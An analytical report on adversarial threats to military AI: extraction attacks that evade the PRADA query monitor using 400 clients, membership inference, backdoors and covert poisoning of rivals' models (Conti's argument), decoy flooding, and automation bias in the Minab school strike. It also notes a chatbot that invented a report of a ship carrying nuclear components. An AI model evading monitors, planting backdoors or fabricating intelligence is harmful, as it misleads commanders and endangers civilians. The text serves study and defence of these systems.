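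The probabilities help to show whether the model is guessing or has memorised the order. If it is only guessing, each digit has a probability of about 0.1, so any particular six digits have a one-in-a-million chance. If it has memorised the order, each digit might have a probability of 0.95, so all six together have a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. An attacker who sees only text can ask many times and check whether the same digits keep coming back. This is a form of membership inference, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memorisation and membership inference as deeply entangled.

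The answers are still unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues mention models that revealed email addresses at rates above 8% but could attach an address to the wrong person. Similarly, a real grid reference attached to the wrong battery could lead an enemy to fire missiles at an empty field. The email results come from older models, and larger models tend to memorise more.

The US military has been considering secure sites where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The passage describes the risk that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Previously, according to The Decoder, models could read classified data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would keep ownership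 of the data, company staff would need security clearance, and the first trials would use unclassified material.

Access control is harder when a model has learned secrets in training than when it reads them from files. When a model reads files, the surrounding software can check the user's clearance before retrieving each one. Training spreads a secret across the model's weights, and no part of them carries a "top secret" label that the software could check. Intelligence agencies limit leaks by letting each analyst see only what the job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that if every analyst's assistant contained all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The person most likely to exploit such a model is therefore a cleared user who wants information from outside their own compartment.

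### Copying the model

Vassilev and colleagues describe three methods of model extraction. An attacker can train a copy on the model's answers, and can sometimes calculate the weights algebraically from carefully chosen queries or use physical traces, such as the electromagnetic signals a chip emits while running the model.

Attackers cannot get an exact copy of a model from queries alone, and guaranteeing a copy that always behaves the same way takes too much computation, so they settle for one that usually agrees with the original. *SoK*, a 2026 review of privacy attacks, identifies explanations of a model's answers as a direct aid to extraction. An army might want its detector to highlight the pixels behind each "launcher" label so that analysts can judge whether to trust the label, but the highlighting would also show an attacker which features the copy should respond to.

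An attacker who has the hardware may not need to query the model. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack, which recovers an entire neural network by recording the unencrypted data that passes between a computer and its graphics processor. Encrypting the stored files does not stop this attack if the data travels to the processor unencrypted.

*Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a paper on government uses of AI, describes extraction as a first step towards evasion. In RAND's small test, knowing the model increased the damage only modestly, but a copy is useful even to an army that doesn't compute gradients. The launchers' owner can test nets, mud, heaters and plywood against the copy and keep whatever lowers the score.

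### An extraction attack by 400 clients

The operator of a service that answers queries can look for signs that someone is copying it. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) tests how well this works when the attacker uses many accounts. The researchers, mainly from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, presented it at a military communications conference.

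Researchers attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. PRADA, an established defence, monitored the queries sent to the network. It checks whether the gaps between a client's successive queries follow the bell-shaped distribution typical of ordinary use, starting only after the client has sent 50 queries. The attacker could send up to 2,500 queries.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged queries that were part of the attack, and recall is the share of attack queries that the defence flagged. The F1 score combines the two.

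| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client sends all the queries | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients take turns | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, and the defence pools all their queries | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, so the defence never began to check any of them. But 52 clients would have been enough, since none would have had to send more than 49 queries.

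Pooling the queries solved this problem until the attackers hid their queries among harmless ones. Precision was then 1%, the same as the share of attack queries in the mix, so the defence did no better than flagging almost everything. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that such a system would be unusable because 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. In their algorithm, the attacking clients also send the harmless queries, so an alarm about a harmless query could still expose a hostile account. Hiding 2,500 queries in traffic that is 99% harmless also takes about 250,000 queries in total, or 625 from each of the 400 clients. A military network may notice 400 accounts suddenly becoming that busy, but the extra traffic would be much harder to spot on a popular public service.

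The published results cover only detection, not how good the stolen copy was. Copying a model that finds launchers in a landscape would probably take far more queries than copying one that reads single digits. The attacker also needs 400 accounts. Schwarzer and colleagues argue that this is realistic for NATO, whose members are connecting more of their systems and sharing AI services across them. They say a state could take over many machines on such a network, and they warn that a copy would let an enemy develop evasion methods "without observable interaction with the protected system".

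### Who would have the access

All of these attacks require the model itself or an account to use it, and people who have either may have easier ways to get what they want.

| Attacker | What they can reach | Reason to attack the model |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy with a captured drone | The detector, without its training images | To learn what the army can recognise and to practise evasion |
| Ally that has received the detector | The detector, without its training images | To learn about sources the army does not share |
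| Cleared user of a language model | The model's answers | To get text from files they are not allowed to open |
| Contractor that trains the model | Images, labels and weights | Little, because copying the files is easier |
| Intruder on the army's network | Whatever the break-in exposes | Little, unless the intruder reaches the model but not the data |

Inference attacks therefore matter most when somebody holds a model but not the data behind it. Capture is the clearest case, because armies regularly lose drones. Sharing models with allies poses a milder form of the same risk, since an exported detector contains traces of the exporting army's intelligence. Insiders and contractors often have easier options than inference attacks, as Smith and Ingram argue about anyone with access to the computer.

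### The Army memo on NGC2

A US Army memo from September 5, 2025 shows how much an ordinary access-control failure can expose. The memo was about an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the memo by Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than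 200 flaws that still needed assessment. According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also complained in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

If the prototype had held a real target list, a dishonest user could have read it in minutes and left no record. By comparison, an attacker using membership inference would need weeks to reach an uncertain conclusion about where some pictures came from. The published accounts do not report anyone exploiting the flaws.

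The Army and the companies disputed the impression the memo gave. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing the Army's security weaknesses. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Collins (2025) reports that the Army said it had worked with the developer to fix the problems. Serious flaws are normal in a prototype, and the purpose of such a review is to find them before deployment. But all these replies came from organisations with a stake in the programme.

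The Army has continued with NGC2, and in June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the platform's shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a system with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials said every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. During recent tests, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. These measures directly address the problem of unchecked applications, but the officials quoted said less about whether each user can now see only what their clearance allows.

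Leaks through a model are harder to repair than faulty permissions on a running system. An army can correct the permissions with a software update, although it cannot undo an earlier theft. But it cannot update a detector that is already in an enemy laboratory, and removing one classified order from a language model may require retraining it.

### Personal data in commercial models

The secrets in a model may also include civilians' personal data. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that personal data in commercial AI models can help armies find and watch people. They focus on foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and on intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

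Khlaaf and colleagues note that companies train foundation models on text and images that include personal information from the web or from data brokers. Details that help advertisers, such as where somebody lives and whom they know, also help militaries choose targets. The researchers point to Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza. These are not foundation models, but all three rely on personal data, and the researchers link the systems' errors to a high civilian death toll.

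They then argue that an enemy could get personal data out of a commercial model through membership inference, inversion and extraction, often just by querying it. If so, the main proposals at the time, keeping the weights secret and regulating only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, would not help much. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a record don't solve the problem either, because comparing the model before and after can expose the removed record.

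Commercial models also create a risk for the armies that use them. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from. Nobody can provide that record for a model trained on much of the web and corrected by thousands of anonymous workers. According to the AI Now Institute, which published the paper, some companies are offering armies models already trained on commercial data instead of purely military models. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial foundation models.

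The point about traceability is strong, and the experiments on poisoned training text support it. The claim that models will supply enemies with targeting data is weaker. A state that wants personal data can buy it from the same brokers or collect it from the same websites, and it will get more accurate records than a model can reproduce from its training data. In one of the paper's own examples, smart glasses sent strangers' faces to a commercial face search service, and a language model then worked out their names and jobs from the web pages the service found. The personal data came from the web, and the model made it quicker to use. That is still a danger, but deleting personal data from the training set would not remove it.

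The paper also makes extraction sound more complete than it is, stating that attackers can extract model parameters without access to the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe the best-known attack on commercial language models, which recovered one layer and some facts about the model's dimensions, far from a working copy.

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can observe a purely military model's answers might still extract what it learned. Few enemies could observe those answers on a closed network. But such a model would probably train on classified reports, so a single disloyal user could obtain more damaging information from it than from any commercial chatbot.

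## How a wrong output becomes harm in combat

A wrong output from an AI system harms nobody until a person or a weapon acts on it. Before then, people usually have several chances to notice the mistake, though the number depends on the kind of error.

### A missed launcher

In the hypothetical case, the pattern on its roof lowers the launcher's detection score to 0.31, so the software draws no box around it. This becomes dangerous when a commander takes the empty screen as evidence that a valley is safe and sends a convoy through it.

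Suppose that before the drone flew, the commander put the chance of a launcher in the valley at 30%. The detector normally finds 95% of launchers, so a search that finds nothing should reduce that chance to about 2%:

(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.02

If an adversarial pattern has cut the detection rate to 20%, the chance that a target is present when the detector finds nothing is still about 26%. The commander, unaware of the pattern, still believes it is 2%. Without a detector, the commander would have kept to the original estimate of 30% and might have sent scouts first, so a fooled detector can be worse than none.

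A different kind of sensor is the best protection when a pattern on a launcher's roof hides it from a drone's image-recognition software. An infrared camera may detect the warm engine under the pattern, or a radio receiver may pick up the crew's transmissions. Flying the same drone over the area again helps much less, because the pattern is still on the roof. An analyst may see the launcher by watching the whole video, but not by opening only the frames that the software has marked.

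Rules of engagement, an army's orders about when its forces may shoot, don't help in this case. They stop people from firing at the wrong target, but nobody is about to fire, so there is also no attack to abort. The army's last chance to prevent harm may come after the launcher has fired, if its air defences can shoot down the missile.

### A tanker or a friendly vehicle labelled hostile

More people get a chance to stop a false positive than a false negative. Suppose the owner's other pattern gives a milk tanker a "launcher" score of 0.9. The analyst who opens the frame will see a tanker if the picture is sharp enough. If it is blurred, a radar image might show that the shape is wrong for a launcher. The rules of engagement may require two independent sources, or a senior officer's approval for a strike near a village. Even after launch, an operator with a working video link may be able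 to steer the weapon away.

The enemy can take away that last chance by jamming the link, because a drone that has already locked on may continue without it.

A friendly vehicle has some extra protection because its own army should know where it is. An officer who sees a "hostile launcher" where an up-to-date map shows a friendly battery has good reason to stop. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Alice Saltini warns that poisoned training data could make a model identify friendly forces as hostile. The officer would find it harder to dismiss such an error as a fluke than a single strange reading, because the model would make it consistently.

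Soldiers have acted on wrong outputs even when no enemy caused the error. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have changed its classification if they had waited.

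### A flood of false targets

An enemy can also overwhelm the analysts who check the detector's alerts while the detector still works well. Suppose the border army's drones film 20,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The detector finds 95% of the launchers, which is 19. It also falsely flags 0.1% of the other 19,980 vehicles, which is about 20. The analysts receive 39 alerts, of which 49% are correct. They have time to check 50, so they check all 39 and find the 19 launchers.

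Launchers are so rare that about half of the detector's 39 alerts are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The launchers' owner then sets out 200 decoys that fool the detector 80% of the time, adding 160 false alerts. Only 19 of the 199 alerts (9.5%) are now correct, so if analysts check 50 in random order, they find about five launchers (50 × 19 ÷ 199 = 4.8).

| Decoys | Alerts | Correct alerts | Launchers found in up to 50 checks |
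|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 49% | 19 |
| 50 | 79 | 24% | 12 |
| 100 | 119 | 16% | 8 |
| 200 | 199 | 9.5% | 5 |
| 400 | 359 | 5% | 3 |

The first 13 decoys have no effect because the analysts have time to spare. The first 100 hide 11 launchers from the analysts, and the next 100 hide only three more. The detector still flags 19 of the 20 launchers, so a test of how well it finds real targets would not reveal the problem.

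A second sensor can undo much of this. If an infrared camera rules out 90% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the correct ones, the analysts get about 35 alerts. They can check them all and find 17 launchers. If the owner heats the decoys, so that the camera rules out only half of them, the analysts get about 99 alerts and find nine launchers in 50 checks. They could start with the alerts that have the highest scores, but they would find fewer launchers that way if the decoys score higher than the real ones.

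What the army loses depends on its rules of engagement. If a person must confirm every target, the army wastes few missiles but misses most of the launchers. If it fires at every alert, it hits 19 launchers, wastes 160 missiles on decoys and hits 20 other vehicles, some possibly carrying civilians. An attack drone with a working link can turn away from a plywood decoy and look for another target, but a missile usually can't be recovered once fired.

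The decoys put pressure on the analysts to hurry, though they don't increase the number of ordinary vehicles that the detector flags. About 45 of the 50 alerts the analysts check will be false. If they wrongly approve 2% of the false alerts, they make about one mistake. If haste raises that rate to 20%, they approve nine false targets (eight decoys and one ordinary vehicle), nearly twice the number of real targets they find.

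### When people trust the machine too much

A human reviewer can catch an error only if they are willing to disagree with the software. People who have seen a system give the right answer many times tend to check it less carefully, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The Patriot crew had little time to check anything, as is normal in combat.

Analysts have good reason to check the Maven Smart System's output. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures became public in 2024, and the models have probably improved since. Analysts can also make mistakes when checking the output, since they got about one object in six wrong.

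The drop in accuracy in bad weather matters more here than the average accuracy. Analysts who learned to trust the system on clear days may trust it just as much in fog, when it is wrong most of the time. They can at least see the fog, but an adversarial pattern can cause a similar drop on a clear day with no sign that anything has changed.

Too little trust in a detector can also help an attacker. After checking dozens of decoys, analysts may start to dismiss every alert or switch the detector off, even though it still finds nearly all of the attacker's launchers.

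### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike is the best-documented recent case of over-reliance on a targeting system, though it did not involve an adversarial attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

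Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US databases had listed the school's compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for years. But by 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base next door, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's remarks.

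Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. According to the officials, some people at US Central Command relied too heavily on the software. Some expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Other safeguards were weak too. Human Rights Watch (2026) says US forces had made improvements in recent years, including the use of several intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian environment. Torpey reports that by the time of the strike, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team looked at the Minab site beforehand. The pace of the first day's strikes also left less time for extra confirmation.

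The evidence for outdated data is strong, because anyone can compare the official label with the satellite images. The evidence for over-reliance on Maven is weaker, because it comes from anonymous officials describing a report that the Pentagon had not published by October 23, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

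Earlier accounts blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. These accounts are largely compatible with Bloomberg's, which describes Maven as informing a human decision. People drawing up a list by hand from the same database could also have included the school. Maven probably sped up the work and led some users to think it had checked the records.

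Klare reports that critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths throughout the campaign. But pictures of destroyed civilian buildings cannot show whether AI, an outdated record or a stray missile caused the damage.

An enemy could try to cause a mistake like the one at Minab by planting a false entry in a targeting database. The entry would look much like an outdated one, and a process that missed a ten-year-old mistake about a school with its own website would probably miss a careful forgery. Since the strike, Palantir has added features that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target, and they have reportedly caught some. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may catch many old records, but it also gives busy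 analysts another automated system that they may trust too much.

### From a false picture to a wider war

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks could make international crises less stable. He asked whether military AI systems could set off chain reactions like the "flash crashes" in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and sent share prices plunging. Stock markets now have rules to contain such crashes.

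Danks does not think every attack is destabilising, because a person working with the system can often notice and correct an obvious error, such as a turtle classified as a rifle. He is more worried about intelligence and surveillance, where software sorts more data than people could look at. If the software gives leaders a false picture of the world, a human who makes the final decision may still get it wrong. His extreme example is nuclear weapons, where the danger exists even if AI only processes the sensor data on which leaders base a launch decision.

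Militaries could require software that shows the evidence for its output, but this would limit their choice of models and may reduce performance. Some sensors also run AI themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when somebody wants to check it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look at it in a crisis.

Armies have always fed each other false information, but Danks argues that adversarial attacks can produce errors that no ordinary deception would cause in a human intelligence officer, which makes them harder to predict. This is true, but it supports only part of his conclusion. Someone who sees the picture can easily reject a bizarre error. The error becomes dangerous when only the label is passed up the chain of command, because "missile launcher" looks equally plausible on a map whether the object was a launcher or a turtle.

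Saltini describes how such an error might lead to nuclear use. Corrupted surveillance could make an attack seem imminent. A state that knows an enemy's warning systems can be fooled might be tempted to strike first. Failures could also spread through networked conventional forces until a state that feared defeat considered a limited nuclear strike. Each of these paths requires several more things to go wrong, and leaders would normally want confirmation from other sensors before taking such a step. These scenarios give little indication of how likely nuclear use is.

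According to Torpey, a chatbot used by a US special operations analyst recently invented a report that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. No enemy was involved in the error, but a state that wanted to provoke a clash between the US and China could try to produce the same report by planting false documents where such a chatbot would find them.

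### Ruses, perfidy and a pattern that reads as an ambulance

The law of war allows armies to deceive each other. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. But it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect somebody else, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts that it may not kill or wound by perfidy.

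A pattern that stops a detector from seeing a launcher is camouflage, and a plywood launcher is a decoy, so both are lawful ruses. It is harder to judge the lawfulness of a roof pattern that looks like random blotches to a person but makes the detector output "ambulance", when the army using the detector has programmed its drones to leave ambulances alone.

Painting a red cross on the launcher would be illegal even if nobody got hurt, because the law separately bans misuse of the emblem. That ban probably does not cover blotches that make an AI system classify the launcher as an ambulance, but they could still be illegal if they count as perfidy. The treaty defines perfidy in terms of an adversary's confidence and belief. Read narrowly, that definition does not cover the blotches, because no person saw an ambulance or believed one was there.

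Under a broader reading, the way the army makes its decisions matters. Its officers chose to spare ambulances because the law requires it, and they relied on the detector to recognise them. The pattern exploits that choice just as a painted cross would. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If an army learns that launchers can pass as ambulances, it may stop trusting the detector's label, which would endanger the crews and patients of real ambulances. But the treaty was not written with learned detectors in mind, and the question remains open.

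Whether using the pattern is perfidy also depends on what the launcher does next. If it only escapes notice, its owner has not used the pattern to kill, injure or capture anyone. The case for perfidy is much stronger if the launcher drives up to the army's positions as an "ambulance" and then opens fire on them.

A pattern that makes a drone label its target a "lorry" is less of a legal problem if the enemy also attacks military lorries, since the label then doesn't guarantee protection. If the enemy treats every lorry as civilian, using the pattern is closer to pretending to be a civilian. Whether a pattern is legal may therefore depend on how the enemy has programmed its drones, which the pattern's designer may not know.

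### Who answers when a weapon hits civilians

If the army fires at the disguised milk tanker and kills its driver, the deception does not automatically excuse the army. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who looked at a clear image and was honestly deceived has a much better defence than one who never looked at it.

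The UN mission's findings on Minab suggest how investigators might treat such a case. The mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Torpey). In its view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. By the same reasoning, an army that knows its detector is easy to fool, yet lets it choose targets without further checks, might also be reckless. The mission's view is not a court judgment, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

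The owner of the launchers would also be accountable for the driver's death. Putting a "launcher" pattern on a civilian's tanker makes sense only if the owner expects the army to fire at it. That is very different from leaving a decoy in an empty field, and a prosecutor could argue that the owner used the army's missile to kill a civilian. At the least, the owner violated the duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations.

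It is harder to judge an owner who puts a pattern on a real launcher that makes an incoming drone miss it and hit a bus. The owner wanted to save the launcher and perhaps never thought about the bus. The rule against excessive civilian harm applies to attacks, and it is unclear whether defensively diverting someone else's weapon counts as an attack. The answer may depend on whether the owner could have foreseen where the drone would go.

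Companies are likely to deny responsibility. After Minab, two people who knew the terms of Palantir's deals with the Pentagon said it was mainly up to the government to make sure that the data going into Maven was sound. But if an adversarial attack exploits a weakness in a model, the flaw is in the product as well as the data. The company may reply that the army chose to use the model without a human check.

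Any investigation would depend on evidence that both sides have reasons to hide. An army that made a careless mistake could claim that the enemy fooled its detector, and an enemy that did fool it could deny doing so. The army under investigation would normally hold the records that could settle the matter, such as the original image and the detector's scores.

### The case for secretly poisoning a rival's models

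In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia before a war starts. If the poisoned models misread American vehicles, the US would have an advantage from the first day of a war. If the rival finds out, it may stop trusting its AI and go back to slower human analysis, which would also help the US.

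Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the rival's models would be the most effective method, but also the most difficult and risky. Alternatives include planting a backdoor and adding small distortions gradually to avoid detection. Under US law, such an operation would need a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress.

He accepts that the law of war does not strictly apply to secret operations in peacetime, but recommends following its principles anyway. Distinction would mean poisoning only military models, such as one that recognises vehicles, and not those that support civilian infrastructure. Proportionality would mean designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. On necessity, he thinks poisoning gives a real military advantage, but warns against promising too much, because it can make errors more likely but cannot guarantee them.

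His demand for narrow triggers matters because different kinds of poisoning carry very different risks for civilians. A backdoor that makes a detector overlook American vehicles with a certain mark mainly causes missed targets. Poisoning that reduces a detector's accuracy more broadly could make it report buses as tanks, and the rival may fire at the buses. But a narrow effect is hard to guarantee. In the Dutch experiment with military vehicles, detectors trained on poisoned images often mislabelled objects in pictures without the trigger, and an attacker who poisons a secret model cannot test the result.

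Conti thinks a rival may keep using a damaged model, and he counts its errors as a benefit to the US. This is the weakest part of his case, since some of the errors may kill civilians. He acknowledges that the rival might then blame the US, especially if it found traces of the operation, but he treats this mostly as a risk to America's reputation. He also warns that rivals could damage US models in the same way.

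Another objection is that poisoning another country's data in peacetime breaks international law. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider this in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, using Chinese AI research as their example. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. But China's research is not an armed attack, so the US could not justify sabotaging it as self-defence.

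The main legal obstacle is the rule of non-intervention, which bars a state from using coercion in matters that international law leaves to another state to decide. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the intended result, not by the act of corrupting data or the type of data. Poisoning meant to force China to abandon a policy could be coercion, while poisoning that only makes a vehicle detector less accurate might not be. They add that there is hardly any state practice to go by, and they explicitly do not advocate such operations.

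On this view, the law would not prohibit all peacetime poisoning, but a lawyer would have to examine each operation. Corn and Jensen ask whether an operation is lawful when it takes place, but a poisoned model may stay in service for years, and the civilians it endangers may live in a country outside the rivalry.

### Cars, hospitals and the meaning of "higher stakes"

AI errors also kill people in civilian life. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign can kill a family, and a system that overlooks a tumour can shorten a patient's life by years. The claim that the stakes are higher in war may mean that each error does more harm, that someone is more likely to cause an error deliberately, or both.

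A single error by a military AI is not always more harmful than one by a commercial system. Many false positives waste only a missile, and an analyst may have several minutes to check a target. A self-driving car may have less than a second to brake, often without a human who could take over in time. Doctors can usually order another test, but a flaw in widely used medical software can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices.

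The worst possible errors are more serious in war than in commercial use. One outdated record contributed to 157 deaths in Minab, far more than a typical car crash causes. Semafor points out that automation also allows more strikes, so even a fairly accurate system could make many deadly errors. Maven raised the number of daily strikes tenfold, so even if the share of wrong targets had halved, there would still have been five times as many wrong strikes. A false alarm between nuclear powers could do more harm than any AI error in a car or hospital.

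Military AI is more likely than commercial AI to be attacked deliberately. Danks notes that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane, but it takes effort to work out where to put them, and hardly anyone benefits from the crash. In medicine, the patient, the doctor and the hospital usually all want the right diagnosis. A fraudster might alter scans to get money from an insurer, but most patients will never encounter an attacker. An army's detector will be attacked because the enemy has the time and ability to do it, and a lot to gain. Danks adds that armies like to send machines into enemy-controlled areas because those are the most dangerous for soldiers. The enemy also has the most control there over what the machines' sensors pick up.

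Frequent attacks can greatly raise a detector's error rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a car's detector and a drone's detector each make a dangerous error once in 10,000 encounters without interference, and a deliberate attack causes such an error half the time. If someone attacks the car in one encounter in 10 million, attacks increase its dangerous errors by only 0.05%. If the enemy attacks the drone in one encounter in ten, the drone makes a dangerous error in about 5% of encounters, roughly 500 times the rate without attacks.

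The car's maker can therefore learn a great deal from ordinary accident statistics, but the army can learn very little from its detector's peacetime error rate about how the detector will perform in a war. This would change if attacks on cars became common, for example because terrorists or a hostile state began carrying them out. An enemy state might well do so during a war, and civilian cars would then face a military attacker without the protection of an army's sensors or analysts.

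The stakes also depend on whose harm counts. A crash or a missed tumour is bad for nearly everyone involved, but when an adversarial pattern causes a military system to miss a launcher, it endangers a nearby convoy while protecting the launcher's crew. Civilians may have no such stake in either side's success, but both the army's mistakes and the enemy's deception put them at risk. Attacks that hide a launcher are usually less dangerous to them than attacks that create false targets, unless the hidden launcher later fires at their town.

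## Defences and how they are tested

An army that expects attacks on its detector can train the model to resist them, check the model's output against other sensors, keep its design secret or replace the model quickly. None of these defences stops every attack, and some make the detector perform worse in ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have so far held up against evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

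### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal like this:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the attacker's change to the image. In the usual test, no pixel's value may change by more than 8/255 of the range from black to white, or about 3%. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change within that limit, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the average (E) of the loss on the altered images.

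The simple detector from earlier gave a launcher a score of +2, and changing every pixel by 0.03 lowered that by 3. Suppose adversarial training removes half of the detector's weights, mostly those on faint patterns in the background. The same attack now lowers the score by only 1.5. The clean score also falls, say to +1.8, because some of the background patterns were useful. Under attack the launcher still scores +0.3, so the detector finds it. But a half-hidden launcher that used to score +0.1 may now fall below zero even without an attack.

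A patch could still work. If the detector kept its weights on the 500 pixels of the launcher's roof, bold paint there would lower the launcher's score by 2.5, as before, to −0.7. Developers can include patches in the inner step too, but the model mainly learns to resist the kinds of change they thought to include.

The standard public test runs AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RAND used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under attack. Progress has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from about 71% to 74% in 2024, and the newest models in Bunzel's comparison also date from that year.

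### What robustness costs

Bunzel examined how much ordinary accuracy developers give up for this protection, which papers on robust models rarely report. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on pixel changes, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, the gap was 8.5 points. Robust models averaged only 46.7% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

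Whether an army should accept such a loss depends on how often it expects an attack. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 95% of normal launchers but only 20% of those with an adversarial pattern, while a robust one finds 87% and 70%. If a is the share of launchers with a pattern, the robust detector finds more launchers when:

0.87 × (1 − a) + 0.70 × a > 0.95 × (1 − a) + 0.20 × a

This is true once a exceeds about 14%. A company that rarely faces an attacker would do better with the ordinary model. An army might do better with the robust one, but only if the enemy uses calculated patterns.

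Adversarial training also takes far more computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Their best model was trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures. An army would struggle to produce a similar set for launchers, since a good image generator needs many real pictures to train on.

With current methods, more computing power probably won't solve the problem of adversarial attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from the results of many smaller models that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack had changed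 some so much that the original label no longer fitted. A better training method could beat this forecast.

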